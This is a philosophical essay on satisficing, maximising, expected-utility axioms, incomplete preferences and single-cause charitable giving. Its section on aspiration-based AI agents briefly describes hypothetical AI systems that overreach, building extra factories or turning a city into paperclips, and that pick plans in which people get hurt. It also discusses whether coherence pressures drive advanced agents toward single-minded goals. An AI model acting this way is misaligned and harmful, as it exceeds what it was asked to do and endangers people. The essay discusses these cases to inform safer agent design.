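Slote's proposal is more radical than Simon's. Slote also begins with a house-seller, but this one asks for a good enough price and doesn't try to get the highest price he could. He isn't worried that the house won't sell, doesn't think aiming higher would be too much trouble, and isn't so rich that the extra money would mean nothing to him. If someone tells him that more money would be better, he agrees, but says that a good enough price is good enough for him.

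Slote admits that even this man isn't refusing a higher bid he has already received. In his next example, you turn down something you could easily have. It is mid-afternoon and you are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator of free snacks is beside your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You aren't on a diet or saving your appetite for dinner, but you don't take one because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks that most people sometimes do this and that it isn't irrational. He calls it moderation and distinguishes it from asceticism. An ascetic tries to keep his enjoyments low, while a moderate person wants more, but only up to a point.

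One might reply that a snack you don't want isn't a good you have missed. Slote accepts that the example is too small to settle this and turns to fairy tales. A hero with a single wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He could ask for more and knows he would be better off with it. When the wish-granter asks whether he is sure, he sticks to his request. Slote says that fairy tales are full of lessons about human folly but don't usually present this kind of choice as foolish.

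In reply to an earlier paper by Slote, Pettit argued that the hero may have reasons the story leaves out. He might fear offending the wish-granter or being spoiled by wealth. If so, he is still seeking what is best for himself, on a broader view of what is good for him. Slote agrees that this is sometimes true but sees no reason to insist that it always is.

That seems fair, but it gives the hero little justification for choosing the smaller sum. He can't defend it as good enough, because the larger sum is good enough too. Pettit calls such a choice "unmotivated submaximization". Money also makes the example awkward, since the hero could give away whatever he didn't need. Slote avoids that complication by considering only cases where nobody else's welfare is at stake.

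The hero would have to reject one of the premises, and McElwee offers him a way to reject the third. Suppose a woman spends Sunday in the garden when she could have done more good by working for a charity. She may not have done what she had most reason to do, but "irrational" is far too harsh a word for her, because she had good reasons for gardening, even if they were weaker than the reasons against it. McElwee is surely right about her, and the third premise is too strong as it stands. But the garden gave her rest and a quiet day, whereas the hero's smaller sum has no such advantage if we have excluded every hidden reason.

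He could instead reject the second premise, saying that the extra money would be good for him but gives him no reason to ask for it, because he doesn't want it. This reply is natural for a philosopher who thinks that all of a person's reasons come from his desires. Others will find it hard to see how something could be good for him yet give him no reason to choose it.

Perhaps neither side can win this argument with examples, since each can describe the hero's mind in the way that suits it. But the dispute matters less than one might expect, because nearly every extra hour or pound an agent spends on one thing comes from something else she values. She then has a reason to stop that even a strict maximiser would recognise.

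### Doing less good than one could

One argument against requiring people to maximise others' welfare is that it demands too much sacrifice. If consequentialism requires the best possible act, many well-off people would have to give away most of their spare time and money, and giving even slightly less would be wrong. No act could go beyond duty, either. Slote proposed that an act can be morally right if its consequences are good enough, even if better ones were available.

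*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An outcome may be above some absolute threshold, or it may be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. Suppose an aid worker can bring clean water to all 1,000 households in a district. With an absolute threshold of 800 households, she may stop at 800. If she must come within a tenth of the best she can do, she has to reach 900. If she only has pipes for 300 households, she can't meet the absolute threshold, but she satisfies the comparative rule by reaching 270.

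Both rules give implausible results when an agent could do better without any sacrifice. Tim Mulgan imagined an Achilles who can magically lift any number of people out of poverty, but who picks a number smaller than the total and says that the result is good enough. In 2006, Ben Bradley raised a more serious objection, that satisficing permits an agent to intervene to prevent good for no reason. Suppose the threshold is 50 lives saved, and a relief convoy is about to save 80. I may block the road so that the convoy saves only 50, because that still meets the threshold, even though I gain nothing and thirty more people die.

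One answer is that an outcome can't count as good enough when a better one was available at no sacrifice. Another, which Chappell favours, is that agents must do the best they can without taking on an undue burden. On that view, I must let the convoy through because doing so is no burden to me, and Achilles must help everybody.

Bradley had considered versions that account for personal sacrifice and thought they failed too. One difficulty is that consequentialists see no basic moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. If I needn't spend £5,000 to save a stranger, it seems that I may also kill a stranger to gain £5,000. Chappell replies that an act is wrong, in the sense that matters here, when it shows too little concern for others. A killer is normally well aware of his victim, while most of us are barely aware of the distant people we could help, and ignoring a need right in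 front of you shows less concern than ignoring a distant one. This reply deals with ordinary murders, but it helps less with a factory owner who saves money by dumping poison and never thinks about the people downstream.

*When Enough Is Not Enough* argues that Slote's threshold for the level of good and Chappell's threshold for the level of burden are both inadequate, and proposes that the ratio of good done to burden should be high enough. On this view, a large sacrifice that would achieve very little could be optional while a small, effective one was required.

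These repairs change what satisficing means. In Chappell's version, an agent must do the best she can until she reaches the limit of what morality can ask of her, and then she may stop. She is allowed to stop in order to protect her own life and projects, not because a certain amount of good is sufficient.

### Ranking options without requiring the best

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, thinks that satisficers can't justify where they draw the line for what is good enough, and that utilitarians shouldn't draw one at all. Suppose everyone has a duty to give 10 per cent of their income to charity. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones, who earns the same, between 11 and 12, a difference of $5,000 in each case. If you had time to persuade only one of them to give the higher amount, a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer either, because the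 money does the same good whoever gives it. But under the rule, Smith is choosing between wrong and right, while Jones is choosing between a generous act and a slightly more generous one.

If the line between meeting a duty and falling short of it mattered, it should sometimes outweigh a small difference in the good done. Suppose the duty is to give $10,000. Smith is deciding between giving $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Persuading Smith to give the larger amount would raise an extra $1,000 and he would meet the duty, while persuading Jones would raise an extra $1,001 but leave him short of it. Norcross says no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith.

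He applies the same reasoning to the line that maximisers draw just below the best option. People care a good deal about the difference between first and second in a race, but they also give medals to the first three, and could have chosen another number. On his scalar view, morality only ranks the available acts from better to worse and measures the differences between them. A doctor who could travel to a distant epidemic at great risk to himself would do best to go, but the theory neither requires him to go nor implies that he is blameless if he stays at home.

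Slote answered the worry that a moral theory without duties is odd by arguing that a ranking gives plenty of guidance to anyone who cares about doing better, and that someone who wants to know only the least he can get away with has a problem of his own. *Degrees and Demands* separates Norcross's attack on all-or-nothing rightness from his more radical claim that morality makes no demands, and rejects the radical claim. Chappell thinks a line can be worth drawing to mark the point at which blame becomes fitting, without giving anybody an extra reason to cross it. He concludes that we have most reason to do what is best but are obliged to do only what is good enough, and that the ranking underlies both.

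A view like Chappell's explains why maximising seems both obvious and absurd. It seems obvious when we ask which option has the strongest reasons in its favour, but absurd when we ask whether someone deserves blame. Chappell's example is getting upset over a lost penny in Utopia. Still, a scalar view challenges maximising less than it seems to, because someone who always prefers the better option will act exactly as a maximiser would, with or without a duty to do so.

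### Artificial agents that aim for a range

Engineers usually train an artificial agent to get the highest score it can on some measure. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have been working on agents that try to meet an aspiration instead, partly because nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for a powerful machine to maximise it safely. The user specifies a range for the expected total score, and the learning algorithm looks for a way of acting whose expected total falls anywhere within it.

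Suppose a machine has two plans. One produces 40 paperclips and the other 100, and the user has asked for an expected total between 55 and 65. A maximiser picks the second plan. An aspiration-based agent could choose at random, with a two-thirds chance of the first plan and a one-third chance of the second, which gives

(2/3 × 40) + (1/3 × 100) = 60.

It has no use for a third plan that would produce a million, except perhaps as a very small part of some other mixture.

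A goal of "at least 60 paperclips" is less safe than it sounds, because an agent that tries to maximise its probability of reaching 60 could always raise that probability slightly by building another factory or counting the paperclips again. Heitzig proposes asking instead for an expected total within a range, or for a probability of success well below 100 per cent, so that the agent has no reason to keep raising the probability.

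Critics object that such an agent must still be maximising something. One version of the objection appeals to theorems about consistent preferences, which need a discussion of their own. A simpler version relies only on the agent's behaviour. Let P be any program that always gives the same output P(x) for an input x, and define

f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the program P does, its output maximises f. Heitzig accepts this and calls it trivial. We can write down f only after we know what P does, so f played no part in producing the behaviour. A program can give the same outputs as a maximiser without searching for a maximum. His reply is much like Hurley's complaint about restating every moral view as maximising, where the ranking also comes after the verdicts and doesn't explain them.

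The critics are right that an agent within its range has the highest possible score on the measure "within the range or not". But that score cannot rise any further, whereas the number of paperclips can always go up. A machine that maximises its score on the range measure has no reason to turn a city into paperclips unless doing so helps it stay within the range.

Some critics would say that the real danger is a powerful agent whose goals conflict with ours, whether or not it maximises. Heitzig partly agrees. He thinks avoiding optimisation is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because powerful agents that don't optimise can still do great harm. For example, many plans would produce between 55 and 65 paperclips, including some in which people get hurt, and the range gives the machine no reason to avoid those plans.

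## What having a single utility function implies

The theorems that critics of aspiration-based agents have in mind are about consistent preferences. The best known was proved in the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it gave each outcome a number and maximised the average, weighted by probability. The theorem doesn't imply that a rational agent has a single goal and pursues it as far as it can, and not everyone accepts that a rational agent must meet the four conditions.

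### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. The four conditions, or axioms, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists them, come to this:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is exactly indifferent between them.
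- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that might give her X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for her, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

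Continuity rules out lexical priorities because it implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it won't make an otherwise attractive gamble unacceptable.

An agent meets all four axioms if and only if there are numbers u, one for each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

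The numbers 3, 2 and 1 captured the order in which Marta ranked her old week, the all-cello week and the week with five hours of cello, and 90, 7 and 1 did just as well. Once she has to choose among gambles, the two sets describe different people. Suppose she can have the all-cello week for certain, or a gamble that gives her the old week with probability p and the five-hour week otherwise. With the first set, she is indifferent when

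3p + 1(1 − p) = 2,

so p is one half. With the second set, the equation is 90p + 1(1 − p) = 7, and p is about 7 per cent. The second Marta finds the all-cello week so dismal that she would give it up for a small chance of her old life.

The numbers therefore describe how she would gamble. Only their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 30, 20 and 10 would describe the first Marta just as well as 3, 2 and 1. The theorem gives no way to compare them with another person's numbers. Telling people to maximise expected utility is also a little misleading, because anyone who satisfies the axioms already does so, and anyone else has no such function to maximise.

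### One function, many values

A supermarket receipt ends in a single total, but nobody infers that the customer bought only one thing. A utility function is similar. Suppose that Marta's Saturday matters to her in three ways. Let m be 1 if she plays in a concert and 0 if she doesn't, let f be 1 if she visits Anna in hospital, and let s be 1 if a stranger gets something he wishes for, such as a lift to his brother's wedding. Her utility function is

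u = 3m + 4f + 2s.

If she plays in the concert, she has no time for anything else and the day scores 3. If she visits Anna and drives the stranger to the wedding, the day scores 6, so she skips the concert if she maximises this function. She doesn't need to care about weddings herself. The third term counts the stranger's wish because it is his, whatever he wishes for.

If the 2 is changed to 0, Marta no longer cares about strangers, but her preferences still satisfy all four axioms. The same is true if the number is −2 and she enjoys disappointing people, and it can be true of the paperclip maximiser. The theorem therefore neither requires anyone to ignore other people's wishes nor justifies doing so. Someone who defends the 0 by saying that it is rational to maximise utility could defend the 2 in the same way.

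### A description that fits any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018) goes further and argues that "it maximises expected utility" may tell us nothing about an agent. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches. A version of the function f that Heitzig called trivial, applied to the robot's entire history, gives it 1 point for each moment it moves as its program dictates, until it first departs from the program, and 0 from then on. Without that cutoff, the robot might gain by departing once and surviving longer. The twitching robot gets the highest possible score, as would an agent that always chose the action whose name begins with "A".

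Shah concludes that the theorem rules out no observed behaviour in a world without chance. Most of its axioms concern probabilities, so without chance they require little more than a transitive ranking of possible histories. An observer who sees only one history can always satisfy that requirement by ranking it first.

A natural response is to forbid such gerrymandered outcomes. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry and a third to get the apple back has surely made a mistake, and we shouldn't let her reply that she values the history of having traded in a circle. But it is hard to forbid histories altogether, because sensible people care about them. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) points out that preferences can depend on how a choice comes about and who makes it. For example, a guest at a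 garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself, because he cares about more than where he sits. He seems inconsistent only if we describe the outcomes by the chair he gets and leave out who chose it.

So the theorem is too permissive if outcomes can include everything and too restrictive if they include only the final state of the world. To get predictions from it, we have to specify which features of the world the agent cares about, using information from outside the theorem.

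### What must be added

We can predict that an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice everything to one pursuit only if at least three things are true. First, the function must rank results in the world, not merely the agent's own movements. Second, it must give one of those results so much weight that nothing else changes the choice, and its value must keep rising with more of that result. Third, the agent must be able to find and carry out plans that take that result to an extreme. The twitching robot fails the first condition and Marta on her Saturday fails the second. A chess program that has no moves outside the game fails the third, even though it aims only to win.

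Shah does expect an agent to pursue goals most of the time if it contains an explicit utility function and uses it to choose, because a function that somebody has written down must be fairly simple. Training could also make a difference. If developers reward a system for the results of long tasks, they will weed out strategies that go round in circles, along with any preference for circular histories. This is a good reason to expect systems that steer towards results, but it comes from how developers train them rather than from the theorem.

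Others think Shah gives up too much. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that even if consistency doesn't guarantee goals, there is still pressure towards them. An agent that already cares somewhat about results, and notices that its choices waste what it cares about, has a reason to change how it chooses. That seems right, at least for agents that can revise themselves. But the pressure is against waste. If Marta cares about music, friends and strangers, and arranges her Saturdays badly, removing the waste gives her more of all three without reducing the number of things she cares about.

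### Two careers and a small improvement

Completeness is the axiom philosophers have disputed most. Choosing one of two options doesn't show that you prefer it to the other or that you rank them equally, so completeness doesn't follow from the fact that everyone has to choose something.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. The usual evidence is what Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose that Marta, at eighteen, could become an orchestral cellist or a vet:

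1. She knows both lives well and prefers neither.
2. If she ranked them exactly equal, any improvement to one would make her prefer it to the other.
3. The orchestra raises its offer by £200 a year. She prefers the new offer to the old one.
4. She still doesn't prefer the new offer to being a vet.
5. So she didn't rank the two careers as exactly equal, and her preferences are incomplete.

Adding money to one option doesn't break the tie, even though she would happily accept the money. By contrast, if two envelopes hold £10 each, adding a pound to either makes her prefer that one. Thornley uses this as a general test to distinguish indifference from what he calls a preferential gap.

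One can model such a person with two utility functions instead of one. Marta prefers one option to another only if both functions score it higher:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 10 | 6 |
| Orchestra plus £200 a year | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Vet | 6 | 10 |

Both functions rank the orchestra job higher with the raise than without it, but they differ on whether either version ranks above being a vet. With a large enough raise, both would rank the better-paid orchestra job above being a vet.

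Perhaps Marta does have an exact ranking and just doesn't know it. The extra £200 might then change which job ranks higher without her noticing, or the vet's life might have ranked slightly higher all along. That is plausible if she has never met a vet or worked a night shift. It is less plausible if no further fact about the two jobs would help her, and Raz thought many choices are like that. A defender of completeness can always say that she has a hidden ranking, but would then have to explain what makes it hers, since it appears in neither her feelings nor her choices.

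Chang agrees that neither career need be better and that they need not be equal, but she denies that this makes them impossible to compare. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that starts with one plainly less creative than Mozart and ends with Michelangelo. If Mozart can be compared with the first, it would be strange if one slight improvement in sculpting made comparison impossible. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The theorem's completeness axiom fails on either view, because it allows only the first three relations.

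Raz also described a stronger kind of incommensurability than the one in a hard choice between jobs. He thought that someone who would consider selling a friendship for the right sum doesn't understand what it is to be a friend, because refusing to put friendship and money on one scale is part of the relationship. This doesn't mean that friendship is worth more than any amount of money. A person may take a well-paid job abroad and see less of her friends without selling those friendships.

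Raz and Chang make claims about what is good, whereas the axiom is about what an agent prefers. Marta could decide to rank the orchestra first even if neither career is better. Incommensurability makes it reasonable, but not necessary, to have gaps in one's preferences.

Whether real people have such gaps is partly an empirical question. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that a person may be unable to compare two options whose ranges overlap. They show that economists could reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete by looking only at how many people in a population chose each option. This requires an instrumental variable, roughly something that affects what people pick without affecting how much they like it, such as a product's position on a shelf. They apply their methods to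 the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

### Options that nothing beats

How should someone choose if she can't rank her options? Sen distinguishes two standards that coincide when preferences are complete. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is better than it. In lecture slides on Sen's view, David Emmanuel Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, writes the maximal options in a set S as

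M(S) = {x in S : no y in S is better than x}.

Suppose Marta can become a vet, accept the orchestra's first offer or accept its improved offer. The first offer isn't maximal, because the improved one beats it. The other two options are both maximal, but neither is at least as good as the other, so none of the three is optimal. If Marta insisted on an optimal career, she couldn't choose any of them.

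Sen's example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. The ass may be unable to rank the haystacks, but eating from either is better than starving, so eating from either is maximal and starving isn't. Sen stresses that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. He calls choosing a maximal option "maximising", which is less demanding than the usual sense of choosing an option that scores at least as high as every other.

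This weakens the connection between having values and pursuing one of them above all else. If Marta can't rank her old week against the all-cello week, she may keep swimming, and no theorem implies that she is making a mistake. But she may also choose the all-cello week, since she doesn't prefer any other option to it. Incomplete preferences remove the requirement that she spend every hour on music, but they don't prevent her from doing so and neglecting her friends.

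### The money pump

The main argument for completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can give something up and get nothing in return. Call the orchestra's improved offer A, the place at vet school B, and the orchestra's original offer, which was £200 a year lower, A−. Marta prefers A to A−, but she has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose she has A and someone offers to swap it for B. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer A to B. If they then offer to swap B for A−, she may accept again, since she doesn't prefer B to A−. She would end up with A−, although she could have kept A and could have foreseen both offers.

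In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends arguments of this kind for all the axioms of expected utility theory. A successful one shows that an otherwise rational agent who violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which trades she would be offered. Few people ever face such offers, but the possible loss is meant to reveal a fault in the preferences themselves, much as a contradiction reveals a fault in beliefs that nobody has acted on.

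Thornley replies that Marta's preferences allow her to take both swaps, but also to refuse either one. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, she therefore refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A− to B.

If she has foresight, the policy won't force her to act against her preferences in a more complicated case either. Suppose that she turned down X and that the policy now forbids Y, because Y is worse than X. It would force her to act against her preferences only if everything it still allowed was worse than Y. But then every option open to her, including Y, would be worse than X. If she could see the offers in advance and predict her own choices, she would not have given up X. The reply therefore assumes that she has foresight and that her strict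 preferences are transitive. If she lacks foresight, she may well lose money, but the loss would be due to her ignorance.

Gustafsson objects to policies like this because he holds that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what can still happen. Imagine that Marta and another person each hold a place at vet school and are each offered A−. Marta gave up A for her place, and the other person got theirs by luck. They face the same future, so on Gustafsson's view the same choices are rational for both, and if the other person may accept A−, so may Marta. Thornley's policy treats them differently because Marta gave up A in the past.

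That is a serious consideration, since people often go wrong by letting past costs affect their choices. But Marta remembers the earlier offer so that her two decisions together don't leave her worse off, not to recover a past cost. The policy never requires her to give up an option she prefers, so it is hard to see why rationality should forbid it. Thornley also asks a different question from Gustafsson's: whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences. A machine that can remember what it turned down can avoid the loss without complete preferences.

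He adds that the other theorems people cite don't fill the gap. Some concern only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does involve strategies that do worse than another whatever happens, but it assumes completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails.

### Avoiding loss without completing one's preferences

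Some policies for dealing with gaps in preferences fail, including the cautious-looking rule of swapping only for something you prefer. John Wentworth once used this rule to describe an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and he saw nothing wrong with such an agent. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that incomplete preferences do lead to strategies that are worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for an anchovy one, then swap that for a mushroom pizza with extra cheese. The agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom, so it never gets the extra cheese. But this seems to be a fault in the rule, which considers only one trade at a time.

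Under a better rule, from Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the agent looks ahead by comparing all the complete plans available to it. It discards any plan that another beats and follows any of the rest. An agent holding a plain mushroom pizza discards the plan of keeping it, because it can get a better mushroom pizza. Marta would discard the plan that ends with A−, but could still keep A or take B. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and extends the result to choices involving chance.

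A further worry is that such an agent will end up behaving as though its preferences were complete. Once it picks a course, it has to stick to it, so after enough choices an observer might predict everything it does from a single ranking. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If the agent meets options it hadn't known about, some of the gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but Petersen proves that some always remain.

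One comment on Petersen's article objects that his rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent finishes completing its preferences when it picks a plan. The objection is partly right, since a single run of the agent's behaviour will always fit some complete ranking, but as Shah points out, this is true of every agent. To find out whether the mule's preferences have gaps, we would need to know what else it might have done, such as whether slightly better hay would have decided its choice.

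The philosopher Caspar Hare showed that chance raises another difficulty. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes holds Marta's place in the orchestra and which holds her place at vet school, and then adds £200 to the left one. Both envelopes give her an even chance of each career, so it seems obvious that she should take the one with the extra £200. Yet however the coin fell, she is choosing between one career with £200 and the other without, and she has no preference between those. The principle that favours the left envelope is called stochastic dominance. Roughly, it requires you to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as good a chance of doing that well or better, and for some outcomes a better chance. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines this principle. If Marta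 accepts it, she must sometimes prefer a gamble even though she knows that, if she could see inside the envelopes, she wouldn't prefer its result to the alternative. This is odd, but it seems less odd than refusing an extra £200 when the chances are the same.

Finally, suppose Gustafsson is right and Marta has to close every gap. She must then decide exactly how many pounds a year would make the orchestra as good as being a vet, and how an hour with Anna compares with an hour of Bach. Her figures could favour either her old week or the all-cello week. A trader couldn't pump money out of her either way, so the threat of losing money gives her no reason to choose figures that favour the all-cello week.

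## How weighing several values can end in pursuing only one

Suppose Marta has settled every trade-off, and her utility function gives weight to both music and friendship. She may still spend every hour on the cello. Whether she does depends more on how quickly additional hours of each activity become less valuable than on which of the two has the larger weight.

### Ten hours to divide

Say she has ten hours to divide between x hours of cello and y hours with friends, and her utility function is

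U = 3x + 2y.

In economics, the marginal value of something is the value that one more unit of it adds. Here it is 3 for an hour of cello and 2 for an hour with friends, so moving an hour from friends to cello gains 3 and loses 2. The returns are constant, meaning that neither marginal value changes as she moves hours, so she keeps moving them until she has ten hours of cello and none with friends. This is a corner solution, a best choice that puts everything into one thing and nothing into the other.

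Now suppose that each further hour adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. A simple function with this property is

U = 3 ln x + 2 ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises by the same amount, about 0.69, every time x doubles, so going from one hour to two adds as much as going from five to ten. The marginal values are now 3/x for cello and 2/y for friends. If Marta spends eight hours on the cello and two with friends, they are 0.375 and 1, so she should move some time to her friends. She stops gaining from such moves when

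3/x = 2/y.

Since x + y = 10, that happens at six hours of cello and four with friends, where both marginal values are 0.5.

| Cello, friends (hours) | 3x + 2y | 3 ln x + 2 ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 30 | below any finite number |
| 8, 2 | 28 | 7.62 |
| 6, 4 | 26 | 8.15 |
| 4, 6 | 24 | 7.74 |

The weights are 3 and 2 in both columns. With the logarithms, they determine how she divides her time. With constant returns, they determine only which pursuit gets all of it, so weights of 2.01 and 2 would give the same result.

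Marta still values her friends when she spends all ten hours on the cello, as her response to changed circumstances shows. If Anna offers to keep her company on the train to her lesson, at no cost to her practice, Marta accepts and gains 2 for the hour. If Marta strains her wrist and the value of an hour of cello falls to 1.9, she gives all ten hours to her friends instead.

Diminishing returns don't always prevent a corner. The logarithm does because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero, which assumes that no amount of cello could make up for having no time with friends. With gentler curves, Marta's tenth hour of cello might still be worth 2.2 when her first hour with friends would be worth 2. She would then choose the all-cello week, even though each hour of cello was worth less than the one before. When returns diminish or stay constant, putting everything into x is best exactly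 when the last unit of x is worth at least as much as the first unit of y.

Returns can also increase, for example if practice helps only in long stretches. With U = 3x² + 2y², the two marginal values are equal at four hours of cello and six with friends, but this split gives the lowest possible score, 120, compared with 200 for ten hours with friends and 300 for ten hours of cello. Someone preparing for a very competitive audition might be in roughly this position for a few months, and she would be right to concentrate on one thing even though she still values other things.

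### A small gift to a large cause

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that people who give to charity should normally support only one. His example is someone who sends $100 to CARE, which fights starvation, and $100 to the American Cancer Society. By giving the first $100 to CARE, he says, she has judged CARE the worthier cause. Her $100 makes almost no difference to the amount of starvation in the world, so by the same judgement she should give the next $100 to CARE too.

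*Charitable Diversity* (2007), a blog post, quotes Landsburg's explanation of why charity is an exception to economists' usual advice to diversify. Buying shares in Microsoft makes "a serious dent" in the problem of adding technology stocks to a portfolio, and two hours of golf does the same for the problem of getting some exercise, so you can then turn to something else. But a small donation leaves the problem it addresses about as large as it was.

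The logarithmic function shows how this works. Let x and y now be the amounts that the whole world gives to two causes, and suppose that 5,000 units have already gone to x and 4,000 to y. A donor has 10 more. The marginal values are

3/5,000 = 0.0006 and 2/4,000 = 0.0005.

Even after she has given all 10 units to x, its marginal value is 3/5,010, or about 0.000599, which is still the higher of the two. So all 10 go to x, although the same function divided Marta's ten hours six to four. Over so short a distance the curve is almost a straight line. If the donor gives a to x and b to y, the change in U is approximately

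0.0006a + 0.0005b,

which has the same form as 3x + 2y and the same kind of solution.

She doesn't have to think that x matters more in general. If other people had already given 6,500 units to x, its marginal value would be about 0.00046, and she should give everything to y despite its smaller weight. She wants a certain balance between the two causes in the world, and she gives to whichever is further behind.

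The result depends on the size of the gift. In this example, x keeps its lead until it has received 1,000 units. A donor with 1,500 should give the first 1,000 to x and divide the rest 300 to 200. According to Econlib (2008), you would have to be both extremely wealthy and extremely generous for your donations to turn the most important cause into the second most important. That is true of world hunger but not of every cause. If the village hall needs £3,000 for a roof and you have £4,000, you can pay for the roof and give the rest elsewhere.

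One gift may also make another more effective. *On Charities and Linear Utility*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a disagreement about how often this matters. One example was the oral polio vaccine, because outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio tend to occur where few people have received it. A critic answered that most individual donors meet such joint effects so rarely that they can ignore them. The mathematics mostly supports the critic, because when benefits change smoothly, the extra value from combining two small gifts depends on the product of their sizes, which is smaller still.

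### Uncertainty, other donors and one's own part

The donor may not know which charity is better. Suppose that £100 to charity A will do either 9 units of good or 1, with equal chances, while £100 to charity B will certainly do 4. A's average is 5. Splitting the £100 evenly lowers the average to 4.5 but makes it less likely that her own money will do very little. However, many other people are giving too, so her gift barely changes how risky the whole effort is. If she cares about the people helped and not about her own record, she should give to A because its average is higher.

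Landsburg's argument depends on a judgement about which cause is worthier, and some donors reasonably don't have one. A donor who can't rank the two causes at all has preferences that no single utility function represents, like Marta choosing between the orchestra and vet school. She may give everything to CARE, give everything to the cancer society or divide the money, because no option is better than any of these.

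Landsburg also imagines that you plan to give to CARE first and then learn that someone else is giving to CARE too. He thinks this shouldn't change your decision. A stranger's $100 feeds as many people as yours, so if the stranger's gift is no reason to switch to the cancer society, your own first gift is no reason to switch either.

That argument is persuasive for one donor but not for hundreds who reason alike. Suppose 200 donors with 10 units each see at the same moment that x has 5,000 and y has 4,000, and all give to x. The totals become 7,000 and 4,000, and the last donations to x would have done more good at y. The best totals are 6,600 and 4,400. The donors could reach them without anyone splitting a gift, if 160 gave only to x and 40 only to y, or they could each give 8 units to x and 2 to y. Coordination gives a donor a reason to split her gift only if she expects others to decide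 as she does and can't find out what they have given. If the donors give one after another and check the totals, Landsburg's rule works well, because later donors switch to y once their gifts would do more good there.

In *On giving to charity*, Felix Salmon rejects the assumption that a person has a fixed sum to give away. If someone gives £20 to a cancer society collector at the door, the money may come out of their restaurant budget rather than what they would have given to CARE. Someone who responds to several appeals may therefore give more in total. This is a good practical reason not to discourage them, though it doesn't show that they have divided the total in the best way.

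Landsburg also thought that people who give because they care about the recipients will choose one charity, and that those who divide their gifts give because it makes them feel good. *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that nothing in the argument justifies the charge that these people are more interested in feeling good than in doing good.

The choice leaves out at least one motive. A man whose mother died of cancer may give to cancer research out of loyalty to her, and to famine relief because he doesn't want to be someone who ignores hunger. He is honouring two values and not only promoting them. He cares partly about his own contribution to each, and the first £50 he gives to a cause may matter much more to him than the second. If he applies 3 ln x + 2 ln y to his own gifts instead of to the world's totals, he divides 10 units six to four, just as Marta divided her hours.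 Giving to both for this reason is neither vanity nor a mistake in arithmetic, though Landsburg can fairly reply that hungry people gain nothing from the man's loyalty to his mother.

So the argument holds for an agent who wants to promote values that anybody could share, can compare those values, and controls only a small part of what the world spends on them. It doesn't apply to most of what Marta does with her week. For example, nobody else is keeping up her friendship with Anna, so it depends almost entirely on the few hours she gives it.

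### One value that always comes first

In these examples, a large enough gain in friendship could always make up for a small loss of music. Some people say of a value that nothing could make up for losing any of it. That is lexical priority, which takes its name from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If x has lexical priority over y, the agent prefers (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) exactly when

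x₁ > x₂, or x₁ = x₂ and y₁ > y₂.

If Marta ranked music and friendship in this way, she would prefer six hours and one minute of cello and no friends to six hours of cello and all her friends. Given ten hours to divide between the two, she would spend all ten practising, because any time with a friend would reduce her practice. Friendship would affect her choice only when two plans had exactly the same amount of cello.

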